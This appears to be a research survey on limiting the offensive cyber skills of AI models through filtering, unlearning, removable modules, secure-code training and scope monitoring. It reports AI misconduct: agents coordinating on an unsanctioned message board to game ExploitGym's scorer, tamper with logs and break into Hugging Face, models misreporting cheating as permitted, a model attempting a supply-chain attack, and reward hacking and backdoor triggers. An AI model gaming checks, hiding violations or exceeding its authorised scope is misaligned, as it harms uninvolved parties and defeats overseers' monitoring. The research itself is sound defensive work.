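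Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page could lose one medical passage and keep the rest. Their largest filtered model took about 7,000 times as much computing to train as an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. When they removed whole documents, it took about 30 times as much. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse on biology questions.

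### From biology to security

These results depend on conditions that security only partly meets. One is that the filter can recognise dangerous text. A classifier like the one Suryanto and colleagues built for RedSage finds security pages but doesn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. This is difficult even in biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Deep Ignorance classifier catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

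Harmless text resembles harmful text more closely in security than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that puts a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during training. For biology, ordinary encyclopaedia text was enough to protect the model's other knowledge. The cybersecurity version needed 4,173 additional documents from the same field, because without them the model tended to refuse harmless security questions.

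Filtering also has to leave the model's other abilities largely intact. A model can lose virology and still write good history essays, but writing exploits draws on knowledge that all programmers need, including how programs arrange memory, how to read a debugger and what a patch changed. A filter that removes only writing about attacks leaves this knowledge in the corpus, and one strict enough to remove it would also remove a good deal of programming material. Filtering by token doesn't obviously help, since the same function call copies memory in a photo editor and in an exploit, and its label would depend on what the program is for.

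Filtering also works only if the model can't work out what it never read. Much of the biology in these tests consists of experimental findings, such as which mutations appeared in a particular virus, that a model can't derive by reasoning alone. Software is different because an agent can read the source code, run the program, watch it crash and try again. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 got its cyber skill without targeted training.

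Some security knowledge, including attack tool commands and tricks that work on one browser engine, does resemble biology knowledge. Filtering would probably affect this knowledge more than the ability to find a flaw in readable code. It might therefore hinder exploit writing more than flaw discovery, though none of these studies tested that.

Finally, filtering works only if nobody can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use facts they hadn't learned in training. A security agent nearly always gets information this way, from source code, manuals and tool output in its context, and often from web searches.

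O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little danger when it merely repeats what a search finds, since a person could run the same search. This is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but an agent also carries out the instructions it finds. They also suggest that a company could use this weakness by giving trusted customers' models access to a database of the filtered knowledge and withholding it from everyone else.

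### Unlearning and the WMDP questions

Unlearning takes far less compute to try than filtering, because it starts from an existing model instead of requiring a new pretraining run. Most researchers test it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions designed to measure hazardous knowledge and introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The cybersecurity part has about 1,990 questions, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). They follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it, and focus mainly on finding flaws and preparing exploits.

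Li and colleagues published an unlearning method along with the questions. As a network reads a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that later layers use to predict what comes next. The method changes the hidden states for hazardous text and leaves the others alone. In the version that later researchers use, called RMU, the loss is

L = E[ ‖h(x) − c·u‖² ] over hazardous text + α · E[ ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² ] over ordinary text

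where h(x) is the hidden state in the model under training, h₀(x) is the one in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push. Lowering the first term replaces the model's representation of hazardous text with something meaningless. Lowering the second keeps its representation of ordinary text as it was, and α sets the balance. (In Li and colleagues' first version, the direction came from comparing the model's hidden states when told it was a novice and when told it was an expert.)

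They applied that first version to two open models, removing biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. The scores are percentages, and guessing gives 25 on either test.

| Model | WMDP, cybersecurity | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Zephyr lost all the knowledge the test could detect, but it had started only 18 points above guessing. It kept its score on college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory computer security, which defenders also need. The ordinary text in that experiment came from Wikipedia, so the second term did little to protect harmless security knowledge.

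Unlearning has generally not proved durable, because ordinary later training tends to bring back part of what the model lost.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the side effects, comparing nine unlearning methods on three newer open models. On cybersecurity, five damaged every model so badly that the researchers excluded those methods. The table shows the remaining four on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with one of the excluded methods for comparison. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the model has to solve in writing.

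| Method | WMDP, cybersecurity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| RMU | 27.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| NPO | 41.9 | 81.3 | 85.3 |
| PDU | 42.4 | 81.9 | 76.0 |
| SimNPO | 42.5 | 81.1 | 74.3 |
| Gradient difference (excluded) | 36.9 | 78.6 | 0.0 |

RMU removed by far the most, and it lowered the model's score by less than a point on MMLU and by 9 points on GSM8K. Multiple-choice tests can be very misleading. After gradient difference, the model still answered 78.6 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly but solved none of the mathematics problems.

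Neither study included a coding benchmark, so the effect on programming is unknown. GSM8K is the closest substitute in these results, because it, like programming, requires many dependent steps without an error. Judging by the GSM8K scores, unlearning security could noticeably damage programming while barely changing general-knowledge scores. The damage varies between models, though. RMU lowered the GSM8K score of Intern-S2, another of the three models, by only 2 points, but it also removed less security knowledge from that model.

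A low WMDP score is weak evidence that a model is safe. Li and colleagues argue that a model without the knowledge probably can't help an attacker. Their argument is more convincing for a model that gives advice than for an agent that can look up a command and test whether it works. None of these experiments tested an unlearned model on CyberGym or on writing an exploit.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried to reduce the security skills of a model near the frontier. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". It wanted to test new safeguards on this model before releasing anything as capable as Mythos Preview more widely. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't explain what the efforts were or how well they worked. They could have been changes to the data, to the reinforcement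 learning tasks or to something else. In addition to these efforts, Anthropic released the model with filters that block high-risk security requests.

The table puts Anthropic's CyberGym scores next to the ExploitGym results from Wang and colleagues.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 67% | 73.1% | 83.1% |
| ExploitGym, cases solved of 898 | 15 | 7 | 157 |

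Opus 4.7 scores 10 points below Mythos Preview on CyberGym, but Anthropic's effort to reduce Opus 4.7's security skill may not be the reason. Opus 4.6 was further behind, and Anthropic has announced no such effort for that model. On Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.6 wrote a full exploit in 0.8 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 72.4 per cent. Anthropic's system card shows that Mythos Preview is also stronger outside security, so Opus 4.7 would probably trail it even without that effort.

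Opus 4.6 is a closer comparison, but it has a similar problem. The change in score from one model to the next is

s(Opus 4.7) − s(Opus 4.6) = g − d

where g is what the rest of the new training would have added and d is what the effort took away. On CyberGym the left side is about 6 points. If Opus 4.7 would otherwise have scored 74 per cent, the effort removed about 1 point. If it would have scored 83, the effort removed about 10. The published scores fit either story. Even the 6 points are uncertain, because the two scores come from different releases and Anthropic may have changed the test's settings in between.

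Some indirect evidence suggests that the effort had an effect. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, and if attack skill normally rises with programming skill, security scores should have risen too. thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reads the system card as showing general capabilities ahead of Opus 4.6 and cyber capabilities about the same. The fall on ExploitGym also suggests an effect. But since Opus 4.7 often gave up on those tasks early, the reduction may have affected the model's persistence more than its knowledge. A new model can also improve unevenly for reasons unrelated to a deliberate reduction.

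Settling the question would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a second version given the same data and the same amount of training, but without the effort. Developers normally compare runs with and without a training change they are testing, so Anthropic may have such a model internally, but it has published no such comparison. The same problem arises with Evo 2, a model of genomes whose developers excluded certain viruses from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering.

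### Storing the skill in removable parts

Filtering and unlearning both leave a developer with one weakened model, so a developer that also wants to serve approved defenders would need a second, full model. Several teams have therefore tried to make a model store a dangerous subject in separate parameters, which the developer can delete from the public version and keep for trusted users.

Normally, every training example can change every parameter. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. When the model reads text on that subject, training updates only the reserved part. When it reads text known to be harmless, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label updates all the parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

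Researchers tested this method by reserving part of a 254-million-parameter model for biology, training the model on English Wikipedia, and then deleting that part. This removed more biology knowledge than filtering the training data did, for the same loss of other knowledge. Relearning the biology took about as much further training as it did for a strictly filtered model. The method made training on general knowledge about 6 per cent less efficient.

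Confining a subject to a reserved part of the model, then removing that part, also tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses an attack tutorial, the whole model learns from it. With a reserved part, the labelled examples have already made that part good at the subject, so the missed examples mostly update it too, and their content is removed along with it. This would be valuable in security, where labels are bound to be poor.

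Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to cybersecurity in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their 800-million-parameter model had four small removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. To measure how much of a subject a model had retained, they compared its loss on that subject with an ordinary model's loss at successive points in training. A value of 0.6 means the model does only as well as the ordinary one did 60 per cent of the way through training.

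When the labels were complete, deleting modules gave roughly the same results as training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects, and used a fifth of the computing. When half the training data had no labels, the value for deleted subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Deletion and filtering both became more effective as model size increased, up to 5 billion parameters.

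The cybersecurity data in this experiment were about 40 million tokens of academic papers. The main part of the network still trained on a large public collection of source code, from which the team had removed only Lisp. The experiment shows that a model can lose the research literature on security and keep its programming ability, but not that it would lose the ability to exploit a program, because the team measured how well the models predicted text and set them no security tasks. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible by any method when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

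Both of these methods work only during pretraining. Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, moves knowledge into removable parts of an already trained model. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from those the model uses more for security text than for general text. Further training teaches the router to send security text to the new experts and updates only those experts on that text. Finally, the team removes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

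The table gives WMDP cybersecurity scores after all the models had gone through the same ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Without REX | REX, security experts kept | REX, security experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 55.3 | 50.3 | 27.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 59.1 | 55.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 51.1 | 45.1 | 34.0 |

Removing the experts changed MMLU by less than a point in all three models. The public version of Qwen3.5 scores close to chance on the security questions, and fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back. The version for trusted users scores 3 to 6 points lower than a model that never went through REX. The separation worked least well in Gemma 4. Its public version stayed 9 points above chance, and its GSM8K score fell from 71.4 to 53.6. Fine-tuning raised that score to 69.9, so some of the harm to written problem-solving was temporary.

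All of these methods sort training text by subject, which is easier for a paper about malware than for a record of an agent's work. The strongest models may have learned much of their exploit skill through reinforcement learning on long programming tasks, where a single attempt can contain hours of ordinary debugging. Neither Roland and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tested their methods on that kind of training, and it isn't clear which steps of such an attempt should update the removable part.

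## Vulnerable code in the training data

A security model needs flawed code in its training data, but that code can also teach it to write the same flaws, and sometimes changes its behaviour on subjects unrelated to programming. These effects depend largely on the text around the code.

### Flaws copied from public code

Next-token training pushes a model to copy flaws about as often as programmers make them. Suppose that in a certain context a share v of public code leaves out a safety check, and the model gives the version without the check a probability p. Its average loss there is

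L(p) = −v · log p − (1 − v) · log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = v, so a perfect predictor of public code would omit the check exactly as often as programmers do. Later training may not correct this. If reinforcement learning rewards code only for passing functional tests, code without the check earns the same reward as code with it.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often current agents write code that works and is also secure. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities in projects written in seven languages. For each one, they removed the code around the flaw and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. Each vulnerability became three tasks (filling in a function, rewriting whole files and rebuilding a larger part of the project), for 450 in total. The descriptions never mention security. Hidden tests check that the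 new code works, then replay an attack against the running program.

Five of the six agents wrote working code in about 90 per cent of the tasks, and the sixth did so in 73.6 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored highest for code that was both working and secure, at 25.1 per cent, and the lowest score was 16.4 per cent.

This doesn't mean that three quarters of all generated code is vulnerable. Every task comes from code in which a programmer once made a mistake, and the benchmark's designers favoured difficult cases. The original code would score zero, because the designers accepted a security test only if that code failed it. The study is also not fully independent, because some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. A Qwen model helped to write the benchmark and was also tested on it, though it ranked in the middle of the models tested.

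Security experts who audited 120 failed attempts found signs of copying. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies.

The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3 per cent of their attempts both worked and were secure. They almost never prevented a program from revealing information it should withhold (0.7 per cent). Wu and colleagues suggest that a careful programmer adds a bounds check out of habit, while deciding what to withhold requires thinking about how people will use and attack the program.

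They then gave four of the agents the same tasks with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

| Agent | Working | Working and secure | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

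For three of the agents, the reminder helped a great deal with almost no loss of working code, so they must have been able to avoid many of the flaws they had written. Most of their code still failed one of the two tests.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found a similar gap between knowledge and habit, though they studied code that an agent reads while it works, not code it trained on. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where CyberGym records a memory flaw, removed the code and had agents rewrite it. They prepared two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere was mostly sound and one where it was mostly flawed.

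Five agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often, on average, when the similar code was flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91 to 42 per cent. When the researchers asked three of the agents to look for bugs in their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers asked only about flawed code, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms. GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in 75.8 per cent of reviews but had never warned the user about it when handing over the work.

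General training has made models much better at attacking software, but these results suggest it has done far less to improve the security of the code they write. *DualGauge* (2025) supports this, finding that neither longer reasoning nor specialisation in code reliably raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure.

### Flawed code as a lesson

Flawed code is useful for teaching security when a label, patch or explanation identifies the flaw, as in XekRung's pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used flawed code to train a model to write secure Python. They collected about 92,000 pieces of code that might be vulnerable and kept the 7,288 in which Amazon's code analyser confirmed a flaw. A language model then turned these into 69,000 requests likely to lead a programmer to write similar flaws, so the model being trained never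 had to imitate the flawed code as an answer.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from worked answers that state the relevant security rule before giving any code. To produce them, the team showed a model the rule and kept only answers that passed automatic checks. In the second stage, the model wrote its own answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that passed. At first the model learned to write no code, because such answers always counted as secure. The team then gave the full reward of 1 only to answers with secure code, 0.8 to refusals and nothing to vulnerable code.

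The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter model, next to those of an earlier method called SafeCoder. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Starting model | SafeCoder | PurpCode, first stage | PurpCode, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, secure code | 39.6 | 97.9 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CyberSecEval, secure code | 64.9 | 74.4 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| CWEval, working and secure code | 48.0 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
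| HumanEval+, working code | 79.9 | 48.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| MBPP+, working code | 68.5 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

PurpCode has little effect on the model's ability to write working code, lowering the score by 2.1 points on one test and raising it by 2.5 on the other. Its security benefit depends heavily on the test. The large gain on CodeLMSec was measured by software that looks for known bad patterns. On CWEval, where the code also has to work, the gain is only 4 points. All the CWEval scores would fit a set of 25 tasks, and if so, PurpCode solved one more task than the starting model. Testing only for bad patterns can mislead, since SafeCoder nearly matches PurpCode on CodeLMSec while breaking much of the code.

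Early work often tested whether generated code was secure separately from whether it worked. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) audits three methods, including SafeCoder, and concludes that this separate testing inflated their results. Even adding unreachable code to a prompt made the models' output noticeably less secure, so the models may have learned how secure code tends to look more than what makes it secure.

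In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) use labelled flaws in a different way. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on code that people had marked as vulnerable or safe, then used its verdicts as rewards for a second model that writes code. They call the method SecCoderX. Since writing functional tests for 24,000 training prompts would be expensive, they reward the second model for staying close to what it would have written before training:

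r = f + v + l + v · l · (1 + s)

Here f is 1 if the answer has the right format, and v is 2 if the reward model finds no flaw and 0 if it does. The length term, l, is 1 if the code is at most 30 per cent shorter or 50 per cent longer than the original, and −0.5 or −2 outside that range. The last term, s, measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

Under SecCoderX's reward, a secure program of about the original length with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 · 1 · 1.8 = 7.6. A flawed program of the original length scores 2, and an empty one scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. This reward therefore ranks flawed code above no code, while PurpCode's ranks a refusal above flawed code. Someone building a general coding assistant might prefer the first ranking, and someone building software for a bank might prefer the second.

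On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SecCoderX raised the combined score, which counts secure code only to the extent that it works, from 32.5 to 35.8 per cent. Two earlier methods lowered it, SafeCoder to 20.2 per cent and ProSec to 20.5. ProSec's negative effect is less certain than SafeCoder's, because in the PurpCode experiments ProSec slightly improved the model's score on both tests of working code. ProSec's drop may therefore depend on the starting model or on how researchers reproduced the method.

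The gain of about 3 points is modest, probably in part because the reward model makes mistakes. Across four test sets, only 59 per cent of the code it flagged was vulnerable, and it missed about a fifth of the flaws. A verdict on a whole program also doesn't identify the faulty line, so *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) proposes scoring individual tokens.

### When insecure code changes more than the code

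In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies insecure code without a warning. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning examples (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

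*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rate of harmful answers as roughly 20 per cent for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. The GPT-4o figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked for producing interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen before the experiment.

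Betley's team also ran two controls. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. In the other control, the assistant gave much the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a security class. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared in this case.

The security-class control shows that the code alone doesn't cause the effect. A common explanation is that the model adjusts its picture of the character giving the answers, much as in Anthropic's persona selection model. Suppose the assistant could be hostile or helpful. After an example with request x and answer y, the odds become

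P(hostile | x, y) / P(helpful | x, y) = [P(hostile) / P(helpful)] · [P(y | x, hostile) / P(y | x, helpful)]

Suppose a hostile assistant would supply flawed code 90 per cent of the time, and a helpful one would do so by accident 5 per cent of the time. Each example of flawed code then multiplies the odds that the assistant is hostile by 18. If the user asks for flawed code to show a class, both kinds of assistant supply it equally often, and the odds don't change. The numbers are invented and training isn't literally this calculation, but it shows how one sentence in the prompt can change what a model learns from the same answer.

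Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea more directly. They added an instruction to every training example telling the model that it was a malicious assistant, then removed the instruction for the test. Harmful answers to unrelated questions nearly disappeared. An instruction that described the code's hidden errors also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed. They suggest that the instruction makes the flawed answer less surprising, so the loss on it, −log p(y | x), is already low and training changes the model as a whole less.

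Those models still wrote insecure code when nobody asked for it. Tan and colleagues observed similar patterns in models trained on the security-class data. The framing seems to keep the training from affecting the model's behavior on other subjects, but the model still learns to write flawed code.

It may not fully contain the misalignment either. Dubiński and colleagues retested the security-class data and found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. They got a similar result by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 90 per cent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 25.0 per cent of the time when instructed to format its answers as a Python string. With 20 per cent insecure code, the rate under that instruction was 22.3 per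 cent.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restores alignment. But Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 such examples and found that a model could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled its coding data, as prompts to a security model routinely do.

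### Partial replications and rival explanations

The effect is much less consistent in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on secure code and on insecure code, twice each, and compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences. For one sentence that began with a friend's betrayal, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the friend with a gun.

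Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both runs, and three more showed it in one. GPT-4o showed it, as it had in the original experiment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in two families of smaller open models, earlier researchers had seen the effect from insecure code only in versions specialised for coding.

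Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to overtraining. In the runs where it appeared, the models had on average already learned 93 per cent of the coding task, so stopping early avoided most of it. But overtraining can't be the whole cause, because they define the effect as the difference from a model trained equally long on secure code. Early stopping may also hide some of the misalignment, since one of the two large models behaved much the same under adversarial prompts whether or not they had stopped its training early.

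Experiments support the idea that the model takes on a different character. Wang and colleagues found that one pattern of internal activity, which they call a toxic persona, controls the effect most strongly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of such patterns during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model without that fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of cases.

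That paper also claims that four unrelated kinds of training data share the same patterns. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) casts some doubt on how general this is. It compared how training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code change a model internally, and in one open model the two changes had almost nothing in common (a similarity of −0.04, where 1 means identical). Its experiments suggest that the format of the data explains much of the difference.

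*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the best-behaved models deteriorated most, but it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's researchers also saw the effect in models without safety training.

Some researchers question whether malice has much to do with the misalignment. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences, such as unpopular tastes in art. Between 4.5 and 5.9 per cent of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.01 per cent in an earlier study of deliberately flawed code. At such low rates, some of what researchers call misalignment may be a general side effect of unusual training data. This explanation is less plausible for the much higher rates in GPT-4.1, especially since the security-class control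 used nearly the same code.

### Choosing the context for flawed code

A developer building a security model needs flawed code in the training data but can choose where to put it. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss usually counts only the answer, so the model can learn to analyse flawed code in the user's prompt without being trained to write it. The answer can name the flaw or repair it. In Betley's experiment, models became broadly misaligned after training on answers to ordinary requests that contained unlabelled flaws.

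Flawed code in pretraining documents is probably safer than flawed code in an assistant's answers, though the evidence is indirect because it comes from tests on stories rather than code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a pretraining corpus for the sources of misaligned characters and found mostly stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did.

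Demonstrations of exploit writing are harder to arrange because the answer has to contain the attack. The security-class result suggests that the prompt should give a legitimate reason for the attack, such as a test on the developer's own machine, but Dubiński's results suggest that the same wording could later act as a cue for bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier experiments in which bad security advice caused stronger misalignment than insecure code did, so developers also have reason to check their data for bad advice as carefully as for bad code.

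An attacker could exploit these effects through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that a model misbehaves in chosen circumstances. Tan and colleagues built a simple version of this attack to study defences. They trained a model on insecure code when the prompt contained a special marker and on secure code otherwise, and the model was misaligned only when the marker was present. The effect was much weaker when an instruction during training described such a trigger in general terms, without naming it. Checking where data came from is still necessary, because ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the marker.

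Testing the effects of accidental flaws requires similar care. A developer can train a second copy of the model on repaired versions of the same code and compare how the two models answer questions outside security. At least some of those questions should resemble the training data, with code templates and the usual description of the exercise, because a model that behaves well in ordinary conversation may still behave badly when a prompt looks like its training data.

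## Training a security model to stay within its authorised scope

A model that accepts only legitimate jobs can still exceed their authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions that the person in charge has allowed. Suppose a company asks an agent to attack one of the company's test servers, and the agent rightly accepts. If the agent then gets stuck and breaks into a supplier's machine to look for a password, it has attacked someone who never agreed to a test. Refusal training does little to prevent this, because the original request was legitimate.

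Refusals usually happen at the start of a job, but an agent can leave its authorised scope at any step. If one command in 10,000 goes out of scope, a session of 1,000 commands has only about a 90 per cent chance of staying within it throughout. Staying in scope matters more for a model that rarely refuses, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, because refusals will seldom keep it from attacking the wrong machine.

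### How a reward for the flag can teach cheating

Many security exercises give a reward of 1 for the right flag, no matter where the agent found it. An agent that takes the flag from the testing software scores as well as one that breaks into the target. This reward hacking is especially hard to prevent in security training because the exercises teach a model to obtain protected strings.

On very hard tasks, group-relative training can reinforce only cheating. Suppose one of eight attempts at a challenge steals the flag from somewhere else and the other seven fail honestly. The theft gets an advantage of +2.65, and each honest failure gets −0.38. If all eight had failed honestly, the model would have learned nothing from them. Filtering tasks by difficulty may not help, because one theft in eight gives an impossible challenge a pass rate of 12.5 per cent, enough to get past XekRung's lower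 limit.

A developer can also penalise an agent for leaving its scope. Suppose a theft always produces the flag, a monitor catches it with probability d, and the agent then gets −c instead of 1. On average, stealing earns

(1 − d) − c · d

An honest attempt earns p, its chance of success. Honesty therefore earns more when

d > (1 − p)/(1 + c)

When the task is impossible and the penalty is 1, the monitor has to catch more than half of all thefts to discourage them. With a penalty of 9, it has to catch more than a tenth. But no penalty will discourage a kind of violation that the monitor never detects, and the agent may learn to hide its violations instead of avoiding them.

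Monitors can miss violations. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and The Decoder reports that the figures are lower bounds because the automated monitor may have overlooked some cases. When asked, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, and they often presented actions as permitted even though those actions met AISI's definition of cheating.

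Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves in other situations. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks. After this training, GPT-4.1 cheated in new settings and gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects, much like models trained on insecure code.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) uses a setup closer to how developers train agents. Researchers at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding exercises where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Safety training on chat prompts corrected its behaviour in chat but not in agent tasks. When the researchers presented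 cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared.

The researchers told the model how to cheat, so their experiment is better evidence of what can follow from cheating than of how often a model starts cheating. Neither study measured whether a security agent attacks systems outside its authorised scope.

### The Hugging Face incident

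The main case of agents leaving their scope comes from one of OpenAI's tests. In July 2026, agents working on ExploitGym problems broke into Hugging Face, which was not part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) says the pre-release model involved was a research prototype it never intended to release.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned over a total of six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

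Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to work alone, but Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, reports that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat for all of ExploitGym. They then spent days working together to make the scorer accept such cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 of them took part in the attack.

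METR's investigators found that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how ExploitGym's scorer worked. This fits the rest of the account, in which the agents already had a cheat but still needed the scorer to accept it. A model that has learned to pursue a score by any means would be expected to behave this way, but so could a model that takes its instructions too literally and treats anything not forbidden as allowed. Records of the incident aren't enough to determine which part of training was responsible. Finding out would require training a second model without the suspected rewards.

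noze also reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. This is a problem for training as well as for investigators, because a developer can only penalise violations that appear in the record.

AISI had its own incident later that month. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a routine evaluation. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another developer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the evaluation. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on.

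### OpenAI's honeypot test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for this kind of cheating, which OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test system, away from the target. Reaching this flag takes about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. A model passes if it leaves the planted flag alone, regardless of how often it fails at the real task.

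OpenAI has reported results twice, in September for its general models and in November for its security models. The November figures come from Business Today, Help Net Security and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

| Model | Reported | Runs in which it went out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 55.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | November | 5.51% |
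| GPT-6 Cyber | November | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber, with deployment safety instructions | November | 0% |

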